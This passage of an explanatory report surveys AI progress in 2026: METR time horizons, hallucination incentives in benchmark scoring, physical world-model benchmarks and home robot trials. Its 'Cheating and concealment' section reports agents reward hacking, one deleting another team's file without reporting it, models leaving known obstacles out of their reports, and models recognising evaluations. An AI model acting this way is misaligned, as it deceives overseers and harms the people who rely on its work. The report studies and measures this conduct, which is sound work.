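The last three rows are only calculations and are too unreliable to plan around. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could completely change the result. If the scoring software wrongly rejected correct solutions to one task in fifty, no agent could reach 99% at any task length. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates, and The Decoder's figures predate the correction. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that there are no data at 95% or 99%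 and that a graph of 50% success does not address reliable performance "at all". He is right about the missing data, but the 80% horizon does address reliability, and it is less than a tenth as long as the 50% horizon.

The two published figures also allow a rough check on whether errors are independent. If Opus 4.5 had the same small chance of a fatal error in each minute's worth of work, its success rate would halve with each additional 4 hours 49 minutes, and its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, but the published figure is 27 minutes. The model must have failed at some short tasks and completed some long ones, so length explains only part of the difficulty.

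METR's data on repeated runs support this. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, it has about a 33% chance of completing a randomly chosen task correctly eight times in a row, compared with 0.4% if it had a 50% chance on every task. GPT-5 was thus far more consistent than a 50% average suggests. However, Wiblin points out that more attempts help only with the mixed third. A firm that wanted to do without its staff would still have tasks that the agent never gets right.

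### When the tasks run out

By 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, and estimates of their time horizons became very imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Human data is also limited for tasks of that length, because METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

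METR responded with harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

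AI models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks are too few to measure a rate of progress, but they show that a 27-hour time horizon does not mean a model can do every task that takes a person 27 hours.

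Other criticisms concern what the horizons mean for ordinary jobs. The people METR times come to each task fresh, like a new hire or a freelance contractor, and Wiblin suggests that someone who knew the software well might need as little as a tenth of the time. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people is small and biased. He also cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. For example, few of METR's tasks punish mistakes, so an agent can often try something, see it fail and try again. A bookkeeper who has paid the wrong supplier can't just start over, and errors in work like that compound much closer to the way the simple formula predicts.

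### Why models state falsehoods

Language models sometimes invent a date, a quotation or a court case and present it as fact, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such errors are a predictable result of how engineers train and test the models.

Kalai and colleagues argue that some errors originate in the initial training on text. A model trained on enough text learns to spell correctly because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out an obscure person's birthday if it has seen the date only once or never. They show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that always answers should be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but this leaves open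 why later training doesn't teach it to.

They answer that most benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for saying "I don't know". Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a 30% chance of being right. If one model guesses on those 40 and the other declines to answer, the first scores 72 on average and the second scores 60, even though the first gives about 28 wrong answers and the second gives none.

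| Marks for a wrong answer | Model that guesses | Model that declines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 60 |
| −1 | 44 | 60 |
| −3 | −12 | 60 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing gives a higher score than abstaining, so a company that wants to top the rankings has a reason to train a model that guesses when unsure. A penalty of one mark is enough to reverse the order. If a right answer earns one mark, a wrong answer loses c marks and the model's probability of being right is p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) marks on average. That is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c), so with a penalty of three marks, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold in the test's instructions to make clear how much caution the examiners want.

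OpenAI published an example alongside the paper, using SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. Judged by accuracy alone, the newer model looks slightly worse, but it gave about a third as many wrong answers. If one mark were deducted for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 and o4-mini −51. These results are limited evidence of how the models perform in everyday use, because the questions were deliberately difficult. They should not be applied to Astra either, because both models date from 2025.

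Penalties help only if a model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. Some evidence suggests that models start out with this ability and lose part of it. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a 2023 chart in which GPT-4's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched its success rate after initial training, but matched it less well after the reinforcement learning that followed. This fits their theory, though the chart covers only one old model. The overconfidence about news sources that Loru, Quattrociocchi and others found also looks like poor calibration.

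The theory explains bluffing better than it explains other errors. A model that misreads a table may have a high internal estimate of being right, and changing how answers are scored would not make it read the table correctly.

### Cheating and concealment

Agents face a similar incentive. When engineers reward an agent for passing a check, it may learn to pass the check without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it in its results, using both software and human reviewers, because an agent that tampers with the scoring would otherwise appear to have a longer time horizon.

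Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security start-up launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat during ordinary tasks. Each of the 20 models tested has a score, which is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, says that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

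| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Fable, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Cheating rates for Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which suggests that frequent cheating depends a good deal on how a company trains a particular model and is not inherent in the technology.

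Even the low rates may be too high for unsupervised work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan, which argues that agents meet such opportunities many times a day. Again assuming independence, an agent that cheats at 0.8% of opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 of them. But the same average could result from very different patterns. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as Fable 5.2. It would be easier to manage than a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario, because a firm could keep it away from one kind of task.

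GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in the tracker, at 0.8%, but does badly on another kind of honesty. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. For example, a model asked to analyse twelve files might give a confident summary without mentioning that it could open only eleven. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, its cheating rate in ordinary use could be higher.

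### Whether reliability keeps pace with capability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on the engineering of aircraft and other safety-critical systems to define twelve measures of reliability. They fall under four headings: consistency, robustness to small changes in a task or its setting, predictability of failure, and safety, which includes how bad the failures are. The researchers applied the measures to 14 models on two agent benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The paper came out in February, before Astra, so it covers only models that preceded this year's largest advances.

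METR's data are more encouraging. METR finds very similar trends in the 50% and 80% horizons and expects the same at higher success rates. If so, reliability is improving as fast as capability but remains far behind it. On the curve for Opus 4.5, where k is 0.585, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a task of fixed length by 1.5. Raising the chance of success on that task from 50% to 80% takes about three and a half doublings, or one year at the current pace. Raising it from 50% to 99% takes more than eleven doublings, or nearly three and a half years. These estimates assume that the pace holds and that the curve keeps its shape far into a range that nobody has measured. But they show how a fair forecast of when AI can do a task could be years earlier than a fair forecast of when it can do the task dependably.

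Results from work inside AI companies are less favourable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to these figures, and treating the tasks as three and six hours long, gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 54 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 17. These estimates are very rough because each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% horizon is especially uncertain because 80% is far above the measured success rates.

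Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar conclusion from more of OpenAI's data. After allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes, and he finds about nine minutes in comparable data from Google. The horizons he projects from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the difference arises because staff who know their own code work faster than METR's newcomers, perhaps by a factor of ten, so the same task counts as shorter. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied, which the difference in working speed would not explain. Reliability therefore seems to be keeping pace with capability on tidy tasks with automatic scoring, but is probably falling further behind on messy work.

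People are less reliable than these comparisons imply. METR's human times come only from successful attempts, so the curve doesn't include a human failure rate. Safety engineers estimate human error rates with methods such as HEART, which J. C. Williams developed in the 1980s for plants such as nuclear power stations. HEART starts from an error probability of 16% for a complex task that demands high skill, 2% for a quick, well-practised routine task, and 0.04% for a completely familiar task in good conditions. By the compounding formula, someone who makes errors on 2% of steps would have only a 13% chance of completing 100 steps without one.

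Clerks make mistakes but still finish long routine jobs every day, because they notice most of their mistakes and colleagues catch others. AI agents may already make mistakes less often than people at many kinds of work. But how many errors remain when the worker reports that the job is done matters more to an employer. A clerk who couldn't open a file would normally mention it.

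## Tests of whether models understand the physical world

Critics who say that language models lack grounding expect them to make the most mistakes about things that words describe poorly, such as how objects slide, balance, pour and break. The tests of ability and learning described so far provide little evidence on this, because the AGI Score leaves out touch and movement and the games in ARC-AGI-3 follow invented rules. Several groups published direct tests in 2026, but the argument over them is confusing because people use "world model" to mean three different things.

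### Three kinds of world model

A world model can be a representation that a network forms while learning something else. In 2022, Kenneth Li of Harvard and several co-authors trained a small network of the kind used for language. Its training data consisted only of lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board. The researchers could still read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity. When they edited that activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new position.

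People who build robots usually mean a predictor. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, writes it as

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ is the current state, aₜ is an action and sₜ₊₁ is the state that results. The action can be a motor command or an instruction in words, such as "pick up the red cup".

The phrase also covers video generators such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3, which produce future frames from an image and a text prompt. *AxE* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed them as general-purpose simulators of the physical world, and that engineers can make the generated world interactive by adding actions or camera movements to the input.

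A system can be good at one of these and poor at another. A video generator might produce a convincing clip of a cup sliding to a halt but be useless to a robot that needs to predict where a particular real cup will stop.

### Planning with a predictor

Suppose a robot has to push a cup that stands 50 cm from the edge of a table so that it stops 10 cm from the edge. The robot's planner gives the predictor the current state and several possible pushes, and compares each predicted result with the goal. For a sliding object, a physicist would predict the distance as

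d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the starting speed, μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.8 m/s². With μ at 0.25, a push that starts the cup at 1 metre per second moves it 20 cm. At 1.4 metres per second it slides 40 cm, and at 1.6 it slides 52 cm and falls off. The planner picks 1.4. A learned predictor does the same job without the formula, by generalising from cups it has observed.

Longer tasks take several actions, so the planner feeds each predicted state back into the predictor and searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted final state is closest to the goal. The robot carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. Replanning corrects many small errors, but it can't undo a fall that breaks the cup. If the table is wet and μ is really 0.19, the push at 1.4 metres per second sends the cup 53 cm, over the edge. A planner therefore needs a predictor that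 gets amounts right and detects unusual conditions.

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models will never supply such a predictor. He spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, then left to start AMI Labs with a reported $1 billion in seed funding (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). The company builds what he calls world models, which Smith (2025) describes as systems that understand physics and keep a persistent memory. LeCun therefore has a financial stake in the argument, as do the companies on the other side.

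As part of his case, LeCun (2026) compares the data a language model trains on with what a young child sees. In slides from April, he estimates that a model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry one byte a second, the child has taken in 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes, slightly more than the model.

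The comparison is weak. Most of what the eye receives barely changes from one second to the next, so the byte count overstates how much a child could learn from it. Children born blind also learn that cups fall. LeCun's slide equates those 16,000 hours with half an hour of YouTube uploads, so visual data is hardly scarce, and developers already train models on images and video.

LeCun's stronger argument is that text leaves out physical detail and that the method for predicting words doesn't carry over to video. A sentence such as "the cup slid off the table" omits the speed, the friction and the tilt. *From language models to world models*, by the French data protection authority (CNIL), summarises this view by saying that language models work "within symbols, not within space and time". A model can predict the next word by giving a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but it can't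 list every possible next frame of a video. In July LeCun told a conference in Paris that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for "real signals" such as video and industrial sensors (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026).

### Predicting a representation instead of pixels

LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), is motivated by a problem with predicting pixels. Suppose a pencil balanced on its point is equally likely to fall left or right. A pixel where the pencil would land on the left is then equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), so a prediction of 0.5 minimizes the expected squared error. The predicted image therefore shows two grey pencils, which is an impossible outcome. Modern video generators avoid this blur by sampling one possible future, but they still have to generate details such as wood grain and reflections, which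 a planner rarely needs.

A JEPA never draws the future. An encoder, E, turns what the system sees now, x, into a list of numbers. A second encoder, Ē, does the same for what comes next, y. A predictor, P, tries to get from one list to the other, and training reduces the distance between its guess and the target:

L = ‖P(E(x), a) − Ē(y)‖

Ordinary video has no recorded actions, so the variable *a* only indicates which missing part of the video to predict. Engineers can later train a predictor on a smaller set of robot recordings in which *a* is a real action. To plan, they encode a picture of the goal and search for actions predicted to lead to a representation close to the goal's.

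Training can fail if the encoders make prediction easy by discarding all information about the input. If both encoders turn every input into a row of zeros and the predictor always outputs zeros, the loss is zero but the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Training can also drift towards collapse gradually, because dividing every number in the representations by ten makes the error ten times smaller without improving the predictions.

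One remedy is to train only E and P. The target encoder Ē is a slowly moving average of E, which after each step might keep 99.9% of its old weights and take 0.1% from E. Training then can't lower the loss by directly moving the target towards the guess. A row of zeros would still have zero loss, so this makes collapse unlikely in practice without ruling it out. Another remedy is to add a penalty:

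λ Σⱼ max(0, 1 − σⱼ)

Here σⱼ is the standard deviation of the j-th number in the representation across a batch of different clips, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If an encoder gives every clip the same representation, every σⱼ is 0 and the penalty is at its maximum. Researchers usually add another term to stop all the numbers from varying together, because then they would carry no more information than one number.

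Neither remedy guarantees that the encoder keeps the details a task requires. For example, a thin film of water on the table is a small visual detail, like the grain of the wood, but it changes where the cup stops.

### Physical knowledge learned from data

Those who disagree with LeCun argue that a language model can acquire physical knowledge if it trains on the right data, especially now that most leading models also take in images. *Beyond Static Vision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for both sides. The researchers showed models five frames from a video of a moving fluid and asked which of four pictures came next. Guessing would score 25%, and the best of the eight models they first tested, GPT-4o, scored 40%. Larger versions of the same models did little better. The paper also cites 2025 work by Garrido and colleagues in which V-JEPA, a video model built on LeCun's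 design, showed more promise on intuitive physics than multimodal language models.

But Li and colleagues also found two things that helped. One was reasoning in words before answering, which raised the score of GLM-4.1V, a small open model, from 54% to 79% on a task where models judged whether someone had inserted a stray frame into a sequence. Guessing scores 50% on that task. The other was training models on examples from a physics simulator, which raised scores on fluid tasks by up to 20.7%. This improvement carried over to kinds of physics that were not in the training examples, so the missing knowledge was at least partly a gap in the training data. The models needed visual examples to fill that gap, which supports LeCun's view that text is not enough, but not his view that the whole approach is a detour.

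The models in that experiment are old. Five other experiments from 2026 test more specific physical abilities, and some include models released this autumn.

### Conservation

Children under about seven often think the amount of water increases when it is poured from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one. The psychologist Jean Piaget used tasks like this to study when children grasp conservation, the principle that changing how something looks need not change how much of it there is. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) filmed 192 such transformations. They spread out a row of coins, moved a straw, poured a liquid and reshaped a lump of playdough, then asked models whether the amount was still the same.

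They also filmed 192 matching videos in which the amount did change. They added a coin to the row, used a straw that extends, left some of the water in the first glass, or kept some playdough in the hand. Without these controls, a model could get full marks by always answering "the same". The models saw 3 to 16 frames of each video and chose from three answers. Six people answered a sample of the same questions.

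| | Amount unchanged | Amount changed | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6% | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 43.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 35.8% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 45.4% | 37.2% |

These were three of the four best of the 112 models by average accuracy. Across all 112, models that did better on the unchanged videos tended to do worse on the changed ones. To find out why, Luo and colleagues gave 62 of the models blank white images in place of the frames. On questions where "the same" was correct, the models chose it 86% of the time with blank images and only about 60% with the real ones. They had evidently learned from text that amounts are conserved, and seeing the real frames made them less likely to answer correctly.

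This is the clearest of the five experiments because it has a human baseline and any adult finds the task trivial. It is also the most dated, since the leading models tested came out in 2025. The results can't show whether Astra or Fable 5.2 would notice the water left in the glass.

### Falling dominoes

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested 30 models, including some of the newest, on pictures of contraptions. In each picture, a person is about to push a ball that will set off a chain of ramps, pendulums, seesaws and rows of dominoes, and the model has to say which of the bystanders will be killed. A physics simulator supplies the right answer.

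The 854 pictures come in pairs that differ in one measurement, which determines whether one person lives. In one pair, a ball drops into a bucket at one end of a seesaw. With a counterweight 1.25 grid squares wide, the ball tips the seesaw and its spikes kill the person below, but with one 1.5 squares wide, the seesaw doesn't move. Claude Opus 5.5 got both pictures wrong.

| Model | Right about the person whose fate changes | Both pictures entirely right | Right about that person, given the calculation |
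|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75% | 40% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 39% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 16% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 13% | 88% |

In the first column of figures, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than the 50% that a model would score by giving the same answer to both pictures. Fable 5.2 scored 69% on a smaller set of 124 pictures.

Ferrara gave the models a series of hints to find out where they went wrong. On the smaller set, telling the three Claude 5.5 models which step to think about helped one a good deal and the others little. Replacing the picture with exact coordinates raised their scores by at most six points, so misreading the picture explains little of the failure. Giving them the deciding calculation, with the quantities it needed, raised their scores to between 82% and 91%. They could do the calculation but usually did not work out which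 one the scene required. Four Claude models that did the full test were also overconfident. When they put the chance of death at 80% or more, or 20% or less, they were right only about 60% of the time.

The experiment has no human baseline. A person glancing at the seesaw would also struggle to tell whether a quarter of a square mattered, and would probably work it out on paper. The experiment therefore measures a skill closer to engineering than common sense. Ferrara also disabled tools for the Claude models and confined the GPT models to a read-only sandbox. An agent allowed to write its own simulation, much as Astra built symbolic models of the games in ARC-AGI-3, might do far better.

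### Familiar and altered physics

A model can answer physics questions about most videos without watching them, because objects nearly always behave in familiar ways. In *InfiniteWorld*, Zhang, Cheng and Peng (2026) removed that shortcut by simulating worlds where gravity pulls upwards, surfaces have almost no friction, or moving objects curve to one side. They wrote 15,229 questions about 3,382 videos and asked models each one with and without the frames.

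GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.7% from the words alone and 55.9% with 12 frames in the right order. Shuffling the frames reduced its score to 43.8%, so it was clearly getting information from the motion. That is hard to reconcile with LeCun's description, "completely useless". No other model tested on the full set of questions gained as much from the frames.

The most revealing task was to say which physical law, if any, had changed. When something had changed, the open model Qwen3.8-27B still answered that everything was normal 64% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 10% of the time. But Sol's low figure doesn't mean it saw the physics accurately. From the published scores, one can work out how each model did on the videos where nothing had changed:

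| Model | Right when a law had changed | Right when nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21% | about 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | about 37% |

Qwen mostly answers as if the physical world is behaving normally, while Sol mostly answers as if something is wrong. Sol is better overall, but a robot that relied on it would often treat an ordinary floor as abnormal. When a third video showed the same kind of change as two example videos but in a different amount, Sol recognised the mismatch only 32% of the time.

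Some of the questions are weak. Zhang and colleagues point out that Sol scored 52% on estimating physical quantities, while stock answers chosen with knowledge of the answer key, but without any frames, would score 58%. They report no human score, and they did not test Astra or any of this autumn's models.

### The order of events

Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysVista*, shuffled four frames from a video and asked models to choose the right order from several options. They also showed models the first part of a video and asked what would happen next, with some wrong options that differed from the right one only in degree, such as an object stopping just before a mark instead of exactly on it. Because they tested two generations of models from the same companies, their results show which abilities are improving:

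| Model | Ordering frames | Predicting what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 58.5% |

Models have become much better at ordering frames in less than a year, without switching to the kind of architecture LeCun favours. Prediction, which planning depends on, has improved much less, and not at all in OpenAI's models. To order frames, a model only has to make sense of events it can already see, and knowing that broken cups don't reassemble themselves is often enough.

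*ChronoPhyBench* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) made ordering harder by having models produce the sequence themselves. GPT-5.5 sorted three frames correctly 72% of the time and four frames 40.5% of the time. Some decline is inevitable, because four frames can go in 24 orders and three in only six. But if the model had the same independent chance of getting each neighbouring pair right, 72% on three frames would imply about 61% on four. The models apparently have particular trouble keeping track of a longer sequence. In one example, they identified the first domino to fall but then lost track of the order in which the rest fell.

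Across these experiments, models are better at recognising what kind of thing is happening than at working out how much, how far or how fast. How large the gap with people is remains mostly unknown, because only one of the experiments reports a human score:

| Test | Human score | Best model score | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation (Luo and colleagues) | 98% | 69% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-VL-32B |
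| Dominoes (Ferrara) | None | 75% on the deciding person | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Altered physics (Zhang and colleagues) | None | 56% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Choosing the order of frames (Peng and colleagues) | None | 91% | GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Sorting four frames (Zhu and colleagues) | None | 47% | GPT-5.5 |

### Plausible video and usable prediction

Video generators seem to do much better. *WorldModelBench* (2025) uses a judge model trained on human ratings to score generated videos on following instructions, common sense and physics. The physics score is out of five, with one point each for Newton's laws, conservation of mass, the behaviour of fluids, solid objects not passing through each other, and gravity. According to the *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report*, Kling 2.6, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, scores 5.00, Sora 2 scores 4.84 and Veo 3 scores 4.80.

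These scores are too close to the maximum to show much. All 11 systems in the comparison got at least 0.98 out of 1 for both Newton's laws and gravity. Kling also has the lowest score of the 11 for following instructions, 1.59 out of 3. A video in which nothing moves breaks no law of physics, so a generator can get a high physics score by showing less motion than instructed. It is unclear whether Kling does this, but the scoring would not prevent it.

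The same report includes EWMBench, which compares the motion in a generated robot video with the correct motion. On one of its measures, where higher is better, Kling scores 0.33, Sora 2 0.28 and Veo 3 0.21. The Qwen team's own model, trained largely on robot data, scores 0.57. The benchmark has only 21 samples and the comparison comes from the team whose model scored highest, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the drop for the general-purpose generators is what one would expect if near-perfect physics scores were a poor guide to whether a model gets a particular movement right.

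Machines have difficulty judging physical plausibility. Peng and colleagues asked models which of two videos was more physically plausible, and none scored above 59%. A judge trained for the task may do better. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) points out a similar weakness in common measures of video quality, which can reward a video for looking realistic and miss that it violates basic dynamics.

Judging the plausibility of a generator's videos, even perfectly, would not show whether the generator is useful for planning. A clip in which a cup stops 10 cm from the edge and one in which it falls off both obey the laws of physics, but only one of them will happen after a given push on a given table. *WorldSimBench* (2024) therefore tested both how video models' output looked and whether it could guide action. The second test is closer to what a robot needs. A JEPA produces no video, so it would have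 no score for appearance, yet it could still be the better planner.

### Hurricane forecasts

A learned model can predict very well when its task is narrow, as in weather forecasting. The news agency AFP reported in November 2026 that a specialised Google DeepMind model forecasts hurricanes better than earlier methods (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*). Learned weather models of this general kind train on decades of records. They use the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state some hours later, then use that prediction as input to forecast further ahead.

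A weather model is a predictor in the roboticists' sense, except that it doesn't take actions as input, because people can't control the weather. It also avoids some of the difficulties of predicting how cups and dominoes behave. Meteorologists have already decided which quantities matter, such as pressure, temperature and wind, whereas a JEPA has to discover its own. The archive of past weather is enormous, and every forecast can soon be compared with the actual weather, so errors in the predicted amounts are easy to measure and reduce through training.

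The model's success counts against any claim that AI cannot capture the physical world, but it isn't evidence of generality. The model can predict where a storm will be several days ahead, but it can't predict how a glass of water will behave. A general system doesn't need to contain such a model if it can run one when needed and judge how far to trust the result. That works for hurricanes because someone has already built the forecaster, but nobody has built an equivalent for everything that might slide, spill or tip over in an unfamiliar kitchen.

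## Trials of robots and driverless vehicles

A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has to predict how objects will move, control its own arm many times a second, and cope with whatever happens next. Most robots that now attempt this run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements.

### From images and words to movements

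Google announced the first VLA, RT-2, in July 2023. Google's engineers trained a language model that could already handle images to generate robot actions directly, according to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. They represented movements as tokens, the units in which language models process text. Suppose a gripper can move up to 5 cm left or right in one step. Engineers divide that 10 cm range into 256 intervals of about 0.4 mm and give each one a token, so "two centimetres to the right" becomes the 180th. Other tokens cover the remaining directions, how the wrist rotates and how far the gripper closes. The model predicts these tokens as it would predict words, the robot makes the movement, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats.

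RT-2 could also use what it had learned from the internet. Researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter near photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It moved the can to her photograph, although she did not appear in its robot data.

Newer designs often divide the work between a language model and an "action expert" that generates the motions. In π0.7, from the start-up Physical Intelligence, the language model has four billion parameters and the action expert has 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Action experts usually plan a short stretch of smooth movement at a time, which is faster than generating each step as tokens.

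### Where the training data comes from

Robots have much less training data than language models because people have written trillions of words for their own purposes, but hardly anyone records the angle of every joint while folding a towel. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) trained a model on more than 100,000 hours of real-world robot movements, or about 11 years of continuous activity. LeCun estimates that reading a language model's training text would take 400,000 years. Robot data is also hard to pool because some machines record joint angles and others record hand positions. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* describes converting both into plain language so that one model could learn from them.

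The most direct source of data is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while software records the images and the commands. The recordings include the commands a VLA has to produce, but each hour of data takes an hour of an operator's time. At 2,000 working hours a year, 100,000 hours of data would occupy 50 operators for a year.

Video of people doing chores is much cheaper, but it contains no motor commands, and human hands differ from robot grippers, so engineers have to estimate how the hand moved and translate that into movements the robot can make. eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* reports that adding such video to the training roughly doubled Physical Intelligence's results on situations that appeared only in human video. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that Figure, a Californian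 maker of humanoid robots, has committed a billion dollars over a year to paying people to film themselves doing chores.

A robot can practise in simulation around the clock without breaking anything. But its policy can come to depend on the simulator's errors, which matter most for objects that are hard to simulate well, such as wet sponges and crumpled sheets.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Figure published the largest recent home trial on 17 September 2026. It tested robots running a model called Helix 2.5 in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that were not used in their training. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* lists three chores: putting scattered objects in a basket, folding towels and putting them away, and making beds. A run counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore.

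The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 runs, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a Chinese account of the trial. The same hardware with the same task data, but without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour, succeeded in 9% of runs. Figure ran the evaluation blind. If the runs were independent, the margin of error on the 56% figure would be about five points either way, but it is probably wider because one awkward bedroom can cause several runs to fail.

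The comparison with 9% is good evidence that recordings of people help robots to cope with new places. But the robots had practised these three chores elsewhere, as Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* points out, so the trial tested whether they could generalise to new homes, not to new chores. Figure also built the robot and chose the tasks. A household that needed all three chores done would have about an 18% chance (0.56³) of getting them all done.

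Physical Intelligence has tested its robots in more kinds of unfamiliar situations but has published fewer results that outsiders can count. Its π0.5 model of April 2025 cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen, though the company said it did not always succeed on the first try. A year later, *π0.7* (2026) described a model that operated unfamiliar kitchen appliances and folded laundry with a type of robot for which the company had no laundry data. The company calls these results the first signs of a model recombining skills to solve new problems. If the results hold up, they are closer to what people mean by generality than a higher score at making beds would be.

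Paying customers still need something more dependable. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) offers them a service for fine-tuning the model on their own data for their own application, so the general model is only a starting point. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) gives results for the earlier π0.6, which ran a laundry-folding robot at a cleaner's without help 92% of the time. The other 8% is about five minutes an hour, so one person could look after at most 12 such robots, and only if no two needed help at the same time.

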